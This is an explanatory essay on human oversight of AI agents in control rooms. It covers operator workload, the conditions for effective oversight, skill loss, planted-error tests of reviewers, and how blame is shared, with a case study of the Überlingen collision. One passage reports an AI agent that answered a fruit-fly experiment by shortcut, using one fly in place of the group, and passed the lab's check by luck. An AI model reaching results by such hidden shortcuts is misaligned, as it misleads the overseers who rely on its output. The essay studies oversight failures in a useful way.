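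Three agents per person is therefore a habit among developers, not a safe limit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on 17 developers who gave agents fairly small tasks, so they could check the results afterwards instead of watching the agents live. A grid operator has a harder job in this respect, because a redispatch could overload a line before an end-of-shift check.

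### More units for each operator

If an agent saves an operator time, the company can use that time for more careful reviews or give the operator more equipment to run, as Honeywell hopes to make possible. The pressure to give operators more equipment is older than AI agents. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) carried out their study, *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, for HSE because the regulator had seen a number of chemical sites cutting their operating teams.

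Suppose running one refinery unit takes 36 minutes of an operator's hour. An agent halves that to 18 minutes but adds six minutes of reviews, for a total of 24. If the company then gave the operator a second unit, the total would be 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour, so the arrangement would look safe.

Having one operator oversee two units stops being safe when the agent fails. The operator then has 72 minutes of work each hour, on units that the agent has mostly been running.

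An upset can also overload the operator while the agent is working. If both units depend on the same steam supply, a boiler fault can disturb them together. Ten alarms in ten minutes from each unit would be within the benchmark for one console, but the operator would face 20, which would take more than 16 minutes at 49 seconds each. Control Design, a trade magazine, quotes an account of console operators with three sets of procedures in front of them because alarms were sounding on three units at once.

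Even unrelated upsets overlap more often as the number of units grows. If each unit is in an upset 1% of the time, two units will both be in an upset for about 53 minutes a year. Four units make six possible pairs, which raises the overlap to about five hours. Shared steam, power and weather would make the overlap longer.

Managers can learn little from quiet shifts about whether operators will be overloaded on busy ones. In the Louisiana experiments, students and professional operators performed about equally well at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A company could therefore replace experienced operators with new ones, or give everyone another unit, and see no difference until something went badly wrong. HSE also warns that when operators are moved into one central room to cover more equipment, communication often suffers and they can lose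 their hands-on overview of the plant.

No benchmark gives a safe number of units per operator. Reising and Montgomery note that even the alarm targets don't account for a unit's size or complexity. Before it cuts staff, a company can test this in a simulator by disturbing all of an operator's units at once, switching off the agent and seeing whether the operator keeps up. If not, the company needs fewer units per operator or a second person who can reach the control room in time.

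## Under what conditions does human oversight work?

Even an operator with plenty of time for each review can be a poor check on an AI agent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers can reliably reduce a system's risks only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions and want to do the job properly.

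People sometimes meet all four conditions. Pilots have saved aircraft after flight computers malfunctioned, usually when the failure was obvious and they had trained to take over. There is much weaker evidence that people can catch failures that look like normal operation, such as a proposal based on an outdated line limit.

### Four conditions at 4 a.m.

| Condition | What a control room can check | The operator at 4 a.m. |
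|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Whether "reject" and "stop" work, and whether there is time to use them | Can reject the redispatch and has 15 minutes |
| Access to the relevant facts | Whether the operator has instruments and records that don't depend on the agent | Has the right limit in the log but the wrong one on the screen |
| Self-control | Whether the operator is rested and has enough to do to stay attentive | Has been awake for 21 hours |
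| Suitable intentions | Whether the operator can refuse a proposal without suffering for it | Wants a safe grid, but refusing means more work |

Sterz and colleagues warn about pseudo-options, which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a broken stop button or the chance to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. A button that works but halts the whole plant is a real option, though an unattractive one. A company can test whether its stop button is a real option by stopping the agent halfway through an action in a drill, then checking whether the operator can undo what the agent has already done. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice.

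Overseers need only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. A second screen adds little if it reads from the same database as the agent. The operator's log, a direct measurement from the substation or a call to the line's owner is more useful, because any of them could reveal that the database is wrong.

Severe lack of sleep and work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders both count as a loss of self-control. The employer largely determines these conditions through the roster and the design of the job.

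Overseers with two conflicting jobs are a more common problem than malicious ones, who are rare. An operator whose bonus depends on output has a reason to approve whatever keeps the plant running. Having to explain decisions can make people more careful, but if only refusals require a written report, operators may approve doubtful proposals to avoid the paperwork.

Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from philosophy, law and psychology, not from an experiment. A company can use the list to identify where oversight might fail, but not to estimate how often an operator who meets all four conditions will catch an error.

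### The case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires of them.

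Human overseers can fail by overriding a system too rarely or by overriding it badly. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk-scoring software, frequently to detain defendants it had recommended releasing. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

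Green's second objection is that an oversight rule can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can buy a flawed algorithm, assign a person to oversee it and blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green would require the agency to justify the algorithm publicly before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Before using an AI agent on the grid, a grid company that followed this principle would have to show that its own operators catch the agent's errors.

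AI agents add a further difficulty, because they can reach a right answer by a wrong method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

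An operator who checked only the final number would have approved that result and trusted the same method next time. But checking every step can take longer than doing the work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about where US presidents were born.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because, as Bainbridge observed, people lose skills they no longer use. The agent could also get worse if its developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train it on them, since a tired operator's careless approvals would reward proposals that are easy to approve without checking.

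This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Much of their recent evidence comes from coding, writing and other office work. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works aren't fully independent. These critics complain that organisations appoint an overseer without providing the time, authority and information the job requires. None of them wants to leave the machines unsupervised.

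### When people have saved the system

The best evidence that human oversight can work comes from aviation. In October 2008 a faulty sensor unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings to the flight control computers, which twice pushed the plane's nose down. The pilots recovered both times and landed with all 315 people on board alive, although more than 100 were hurt.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, also began with false sensor readings. The pilots of the first, Lion Air flight 610, didn't know that the software pushing the nose down existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The pilots of the second, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, knew about the software and switched off the motor it was using, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the Lion Air crew lacked access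 to a crucial fact and the Ethiopian crew lacked the power to change the outcome.

A day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They also knew nothing about the software, but they switched off the motor and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them. Because the same fault led to such different outcomes, it is hard to say in general whether people can rescue a system like this.

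Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, reviewed Qantas 72, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and two engine failures. They concluded that experienced crews made well-timed, effective decisions and that time pressure made it harder to respond well. The FAA chose the five accidents as pertinent examples, and Chandra and colleagues call some of their inferences speculative. Five accidents are also too few to separate the effect of experience from that of the aircraft's design.

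Rescues are hard to count because a successful one often leaves no record. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, point out that aviation collects large amounts of data on errors but very little on the actions that prevent accidents. A planner who reads only accident reports will therefore underestimate what pilots contribute to safety.

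*The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), by the pilots' union ALPA, tries to fill the gap by estimating how often pilots intervene. It starts from 629,000 successful flights for each accident and from audits in which pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which gives 125,800 flights with a malfunction per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, the upper figure that Holbrook and colleagues mention, pilots intervene about 157,000 times for each such accident.

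The arithmetic is correct, but handling a malfunction isn't the same as preventing an accident. If one in 1,000 of those malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, pilots prevented 157 accidents for each one they helped to cause. If the rate is one in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two. Nobody knows the true rate. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* reports that there is "little or no quantitative data" on how many accidents crews avert, which is why NASA and the FAA have tried to measure the pilot's contribution directly by staging hydraulic failures in a Boeing 737-800 simulator.

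### Why pilots do better than judges

A pilot whose aircraft dives knows within a second that something is wrong, can compare several instruments and soon finds out whether a correction has worked. A judge who wrongly overrides a risk score and jails a defendant may never find out, because a defendant in jail can't show that release would have been safe. Pilots also practise handling failures in simulators, while a judge may get no practice with faulty scores.

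Human overseers can make up for some of this when they know facts that the software lacks. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They may have done better because such staff often know things about a family that a score leaves out.

Control rooms have both kinds of problem. If the agent stopped during a redispatch, after lowering station A but before raising station B, the imbalance would be visible and the operator would probably deal with it much as a trained pilot would. The outdated limit is more like the judge's problem. Everything on the screen looks normal, and if the damaged fitting happens to hold, the operator may never learn that the approval was a mistake. But the operator has an advantage over the judge, because the correct limit exists and takes only a minute to look up.

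Aviation's rescues are good evidence that people can take over from an agent that fails visibly, but not that they will catch an agent that is wrong without any obvious sign of failure.

### Skills fade

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence of skill loss. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so some of the drop could reflect different patients or less effort.

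Airline pilots have a similar problem. According to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, the FAA estimates that automation is used for 90% of flight time. Gan and Gan cite simulator research which found that pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were. This finding is worrying for control rooms because most of the work there is thinking.

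Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that has an automated checker and pays to keep its people in practice. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation rationally spends less on maintaining that skill. The table gives the share of errors that three such organisations catch.

| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
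|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented costs, not from measurements. They also don't imply that a company should buy a worse checker. Averaged over a long period, including failures, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst missed 15.0%. But this average assumes that errors are no more common when the checker is down. On a power grid, a storm or cyberattack could disable the software and disturb the network at the same time.

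A promise to retrain operators after a failure isn't enough, because training takes time. Suppose operators lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. To have the minimum skill needed in the fourth month of an outage, they must start the outage with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum.

### Does practice prevent it?

Regular practice probably slows the loss of skill, though no long controlled trial seems to have proved it. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total experience was. This suggests that veterans can't rely on skills from ten years ago. But pilots who fly more may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

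Some regulators require recent practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must otherwise complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days. But if an agent did most of the work, an operator could complete five shifts without making a difficult decision. Counting the problems that operators diagnose without help would be a better measure. Unaided practice has been hard to track in aviation. The FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later the Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

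Operators can practise most safely on a live grid during quiet hours, with the agent monitoring the grid but not advising. They should do the whole task, from noticing a problem to choosing the remedy, because entering a redispatch that the agent has already worked out exercises neither skill.

Simulator training is better for emergencies, which are too dangerous to stage in a working refinery. US reactor operators practise specified abnormal events and take an operating test every year. However, instructors can only simulate failures they have thought of. Claims Journal (2013) reported that an FAA–industry working group was especially concerned about failures for which pilots have no checklist, or only one that doesn't quite fit. Trainers should therefore change the scenarios often and include some that no written procedure covers.

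**Seeing the agent's mistakes** also seems to help. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. The experiment had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they became better at checking but no more doubtful of themselves.

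The same experiment suggests that training should also cover the operator's own field. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A week on power flows may therefore help a grid operator more than a week on how language models work.

### A second reviewer and rotation

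A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, so together they catch 84%.

Now suppose that both people use the same faulty database, so neither can see 20% of the errors. To catch 60% of all errors, each must catch 75% of the rest. Both then miss 0.25 × 0.25 of the rest, which is 5% of all errors, plus the 20% that neither can see. Together they catch 75%, and adding a third person who uses the same database could never raise that above 80%.

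Reviewers can make the same errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Two AI reviewers can be worse still. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents built on similar models can have the same weaknesses and reinforce each other's mistakes.

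The second reviewer should therefore use a different source and decide before hearing the first reviewer's decision. At 4 a.m., that means reading the log or ringing the line's owner rather than relying on the agent's display. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends something similar for a single reviewer, who would record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation.

There is less evidence for rotation. Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored people's ability to spot rare signals, so swapping desks may help if the new task is different enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest rotating people between work with AI and work without it, which would also give them practice at working without it. But every swap requires a handover. If the operator who took the call at 3:20 had changed desks at 3:30, the next operator might have had only the log entry to tell them about the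 limit.

### Testing oversight with planted errors

A company can't learn much about how carefully its operators review an agent's actions from how often they refuse them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that anyone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing it. But a good agent makes so few errors that a careful operator could easily work for weeks with nothing to refuse.

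Planting errors in a simulator gets around this. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing judgement that a control room could adapt:

1. Engineers establish the correct action in a scenario independently of the agent.
2. They change one thing, such as entering a lower limit in the log but not in the agent's database.
3. The operator handles a mixture of sound and flawed proposals, along with the usual phone calls and alarms.
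4. The testers record each decision, how long it took and the operator's reason for it.

An operator's reason for rejecting the 75 MW redispatch matters. Rejecting it as too expensive would protect the damaged line only by luck, much as the fruit-fly agent got its answer by luck.

Suppose the company wants evidence that an operator catches at least 90% of such errors. As with the Greek grid assistant's clean runs, the chance of a perfect score on n independent trials is pⁿ. For a true rate of exactly 90%:

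- 0.9²⁸ = 0.052
- 0.9²⁹ = 0.047

An operator whose true detection rate is 90% or lower has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on 29 trials. A perfect score therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, while a perfect score on 28 trials falls just short. A company that allows a few misses needs a longer test and must choose its length in advance.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed |
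|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

An operator who catches 95% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 in a perfect-score test, so a single miss does not prove incompetence.

Making the errors independent is also difficult. Twenty-nine outdated line limits are one kind of error repeated, and an operator who spots the first will look for the others. The errors need to vary and be spread over many sessions. If 29 operators face one error each, the result describes the crew as a whole and could hide one operator who would miss half of such errors.

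False alarms need measuring because an operator who rejected everything would score 29 out of 29. Sensitivity, the measure Benk and Miller used, accounts for this. Someone who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good proposals has a sensitivity of 2.9. If they wrongly reject 40%, it falls to 1.5. Even a 5% rate would be a nuisance, because if one proposal in 500 were wrong, the operator would reject about 25 good proposals for every bad one they received. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would still leave a standard error of about 0.25 in the sensitivity.

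**Response time** matters because a correct refusal can come too late. If an agent acts unless the operator vetoes it, testers should count a detection after the deadline as a miss. The average response time is not enough, because an operator who usually takes three minutes but sometimes takes 20 would look fast enough for a 15-minute limit.

**Night shifts** need their own trials, ideally at 4 a.m. after several hours of real work, because trials held at 10 a.m. mostly measure how operators perform at that hour. If only nine of the 29 trials take place at night, a perfect score on those nine supports a night-shift detection rate of just 72%, by the same formula.

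People also look harder for errors when they know they are being tested, especially if one proposal in ten is wrong instead of one in 500. Testers can reduce this effect by mixing a few errors into long sessions that have another purpose, such as practising a new procedure. *Known Good, Known Bad* compares a neutral condition with one in which the person or system being tested knows about the audit. If operators caught 95% of errors in announced tests and 70% in ordinary simulator sessions, the lower figure would be the better estimate of what they catch on a normal night, though it might still be too high.

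Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting errors in everyday work and giving operators who miss one a break, a rotation or retraining. This would test operators under the conditions closest to normal. In a control room, the software would have to block the planted action even if the operator approved it, and a fault in that block could cause a real overload. Operators should also know about the practice, and managers shouldn't use the scores to punish them, or operators may start to neglect the grid while they hunt for planted errors.

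Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers a language model had drawn from databases. Some caught every planted error of their kind and others caught 70–90%, but the overall system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Those were software checks, so the size of the gap may not apply to people. Still, a control room should copy its planted errors from real incidents and near misses wherever it can, because an engineer who invents an error already knows where to look for it.

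## Who should answer when an operator and an agent get it wrong?

Even a crew that does well in tests with planted errors will sometimes approve a bad proposal. Suppose the grid operator approves the 75 MW redispatch at 4:06 a.m., the second line fails at its damaged fitting, and a town loses power. The operator approved the redispatch but didn't write the roster, buy the agent or decide which records it could read.

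### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. Somebody who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

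This arrangement fails when a machine learns on the job, because no manual can describe behaviour the machine hasn't acquired yet. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Nobody told it to, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. People also lack control when a machine is too fast for them to supervise or has better information than they do. Matthias's examples include the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

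This argument does not apply well to the redispatch. A language model is hard to predict, but this agent did what its makers would expect given a limit of 450 MW. The grid company also knew why the database might be wrong, because the rules allowed a limit agreed by phone to be entered a day later.

A more general objection is that employers and manufacturers already have duties that cover unpredictable machines. An employer has to staff the control room and choose suitable equipment. A manufacturer has to test its product and warn buyers about its weaknesses. Either can fail in these duties without foreseeing the exact mistake. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that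 people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they know the result is random.

The objection works well for explanation and compensation, because a company can always explain why it relied on an agent, and some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. It works less well for blame, because perhaps nobody deserves blame if everyone took proper care and the agent still did something that no reasonable test would have revealed. This already happens with ordinary machines. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, we blame nobody and share the cost. AI agents could make such cases more common, but most control-room failures will probably involve somebody who skipped a test, ignored a warning or understaffed a shift.

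### Blame on the nearest person

A more practical worry is that people will blame somebody who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that were still supplying it. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident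 mainly to human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that the pipe whose blockage started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to ending the explanation there. Although engineers had designed the display and managers had put off the repair, "human error" usually means an error by the operator.

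Certification can have the same effect. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A bad handover therefore counts as the pilot's failure, even if few pilots could have managed it. A contract for an AI agent could likewise treat the agent as sound whenever it displays a prompt and waits for approval.

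Elish's cases show how a crumple zone forms, but not how often, because Elish picked them to illustrate the idea. In Elish's counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and months of inquiries had already identified the fault when the press reported it. So people are most likely to blame the operator in the first days after an accident, before anyone has examined the machine.

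### What would count as control?

If responsibility depends on control, a company needs to know when somebody has control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their theory for autonomous weapons. Many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had defined the phrase precisely. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, because a person can press a button each time a light comes on without having the information or the options to do anything else. They propose two conditions that meaningful control must meet.

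**Tracking** means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant facts or human reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software for telling wolves from huskies in photographs. The software was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The agent at 4 a.m. has the same defect, because it proposes moving 75 MW whether the fitting is sound or damaged.

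**Tracing** means being able to follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person needn't be the one who acted last. Drunk drivers may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible instead.

In a control room, the tracing condition creates duties for both operators and designers. Operators should check beforehand whether the system will let them do their job properly, and designers have to make that check possible. A company couldn't satisfy the condition just by putting the operator's name on every approval, because an operator who doesn't know that the agent ignores the log can't understand what the system will do.

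The theory is more useful for identifying the people who should answer than for dividing blame among them. It is also based on philosophical argument, so it doesn't provide a way to measure how much tracking is enough. Both conditions are still useful for examining real accidents.

### The night at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board the two planes died, many of them schoolchildren. The causes included a roster that seems likely to have caused fatigue, missing equipment, and an automatic system whose advice conflicted with the controller's instructions, though no AI was involved. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the night almost second by second.

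Zurich controllers from the Swiss company Skyguide were responsible for the airspace, and two were on the night shift. At about 11:15 p.m. local time, one went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, as controllers usually did until traffic picked up in the morning. The other was left to control the whole airspace, with an assistant who wasn't qualified to control traffic. The controller had also taken over some of the supervisor's duties, for which Skyguide hadn't trained him.

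Technicians had arrived a few minutes earlier to reorganise the airspace sectors. They switched the radar to a backup mode, which turned off the visual warning for aircraft getting too close to each other. Nothing on the screen showed the controller that the warning was off. He should have read the written notices about the work but hadn't, and they didn't explicitly describe this effect.

A technician then asked to disconnect the main telephone system, and the controller refused because he needed it. A few minutes later the system manager, who was about to go home, asked again, saying the phones would be back in about 15 minutes and a backup was available. The controller agreed, but the backup turned out to be faulty.

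A delayed Airbus was approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport. To guide it, the controller had to move to a second workstation with a different radio frequency and a map on a different scale, and he spent some time trying to phone the airport. Meanwhile, the other two planes were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own warning system was working, got an alert about two minutes before the collision, and Karlsruhe tried to phone Zurich eleven times.

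The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. As he finished speaking, the collision avoidance systems on both planes (known as TCAS) issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the pilot in command replied, meaning the controller. Both planes descended. The cargo crew reported their descent, but the Airbus called at the same time and the controller didn't hear their report. He believed he had solved the problem and had turned back to the Airbus.

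### The last act and the earlier choices

The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew had flown against the TCAS instruction. It also found systemic causes. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide's managers hadn't made sure that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and for years they had tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

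These causes differ in how long people had to think about them.

| Choice | Who made it | Time before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating one controller at night | Skyguide's managers | Years |
| Planning the work without a risk assessment | Skyguide's managers and technical staff | At least six days |
| Disconnecting the phones | The system manager asked and the controller agreed | About 12 minutes |
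| Sending the Russian plane down | The controller | 43 seconds |
| Following the controller instead of TCAS | The Russian crew | About 35 seconds |

The controller was partly to blame. The BFU says regular checks of the radar should have revealed the conflict. But the managers had far more time and had already received a warning. In May 2001 the same controller, also working alone, had let two aircraft get too close. Skyguide held a 30-minute debriefing and added a distance scale to its radar screens, but that scale was one of the features missing on the night of the collision.

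Skyguide's rules for daytime work by a single controller also required a supervisor to keep checking on the controller and to send help if necessary. Neither was possible at night. After two near misses, Swiss authorities questioned single-controller work, and the company replied that the practice was common elsewhere. Its safety unit didn't know the sector work was taking place.

The BFU's report states at the start that its purpose is not to assign blame, but journalists read it as assigning blame. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the controller was "to blame", and Swissinfo's headline was *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. In the trade press, FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* instead called Skyguide the most widely criticised party. The general news concentrated on the people who acted last, which is close to what Elish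 describes.

According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. In September 2007 a Swiss judge convicted four of them. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project received a suspended fine. The judge acquitted the other four, including the shift supervisor and the controller who had been resting, partly because it had been common practice for one controller to work alone in light traffic.

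The controller at the desk never stood trial because a man who had lost family members in the crash killed him at his home in February 2004. The verdicts therefore leave open how the court would have judged the last person to act, but they show that a court can separate the managers' choices from the controller's and punish people who weren't in the room.

Prosecutors didn't charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he hadn't known about the conditions and had no direct responsibility for them. That may be fair to him, but as a general rule it rewards executives for not finding out. A company that puts an AI agent in its control room should name a senior manager whose job includes knowing how operators actually oversee it at night.

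### Answerable for what?

Besides being fair, holding operators accountable may make them more careful, because they expect to have to explain their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Volunteers performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers held some volunteers accountable for overall performance, others for decision accuracy, response time or keeping a moving target centred, and one group for nothing.

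Volunteers held accountable for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias, making fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for speed or for the tracking task didn't have the same effect, probably because people put their effort into what they will have to explain, and they can respond quickly without rechecking the evidence.

The result suggests that if a manager reviews how many proposals each operator clears per hour, or how many megawatt-hours the plant delivers, the operator is accountable but has a reason to check less. A grid company that wants operators to compare 410 MW with the right limit should ask them about their checks.

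The volunteers weren't professional operators, and the sessions were short. In the 1998 experiment in which airline pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Professionals already answer for their work, so another reminder may add little.

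Accountability can also make operators defensive. Suppose a proposal has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a bad action does 20 times as much harm as refusing a good one. If refusing a good proposal costs 1 unit, the expected costs are:

- approving: 0.01 × 20 = 0.2
- refusing: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

The operator should approve. But if the company punishes a bad approval so harshly that the operator loses 200 units, approving carries an expected loss of 2 and the operator is better off refusing. An operator could also send every decision to the supervisor, which would look conscientious but tire the supervisor instead.

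Punishing operators can also discourage them from reporting problems. Skyguide had an internal scheme for reporting safety incidents, but the BFU found that some controllers avoided it because they suspected the company might use reports to punish them. The scheme therefore couldn't identify sources of error. A grid company would lose much more from unreported problems than it would gain from punishing one careless approval, because operators who notice that the agent has used an outdated limit may be the only people who know.

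The best compromise is probably to require explanations routinely but punish rarely. Each week, a supervisor could pick a few decisions, including some that turned out well and some that turned out badly, and ask the operator what they checked. That would keep operators attentive to accuracy without making each refusal or report a risk to them. Managers would still discipline people who falsify the log or knowingly ignore a limit. Whether this works depends on managers keeping to the policy after a serious accident, when they will have the strongest reason to abandon it.

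### Dividing the duties at 4 a.m.

At least five parties had some control over the redispatch. One was the integrator, the firm that connected the agent to the grid company's data and tools. Another was the model developer, which trained the general-purpose language model inside the agent and probably knows nothing about this grid.

| Who | What they could control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
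| Operator | Reading the log, phoning the line's owner, refusing | Approving without comparing the flow with the limit agreed at 3:20 |
| Shift supervisor | Breaks, relief and a second check | Leaving a tired operator to approve a redispatch alone |
| Grid company | Staffing, the choice of agent and how temporary limits reach it | Letting the agent rely on a database that the company knew could be out of date |
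| Integrator | Which records the agent reads and what the display shows | Presenting 450 MW as current, and not testing with outdated limits |
| Model developer | The model's behaviour and documentation | Known weaknesses that it didn't disclose, or changes that it didn't announce |

These duties overlap, and one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. Even if the integrator was responsible for connecting the agent to the log, the company should have noticed in testing that the connection was missing. Holding one party more accountable doesn't make another less so, but blame and compensation are more like fixed amounts that the parties divide, which is one reason companies may try to push them onto somebody else.

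The details could change the order of the list. If the integrator had recommended a form for temporary limits and the company had rejected it to save money, the company would have the most to explain. If the agent had received the correct 400 MW limit and the model had misread it, investigators should look first at the developer and at how the integrator tested the model. In the case as it stands, the developer has the least to answer for, because a perfect model would have made the same proposal from the same data.

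The company bears the most responsibility, in disputes between shifts as much as in court, because only the company could have changed every other part of the arrangement.

### How circumstances change fair blame

The operator's share of the responsibility depends on what a careful person could have done in the same position. Small changes in the circumstances make a large difference to that share.

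| Change | Effect on fair blame |
|---|---|
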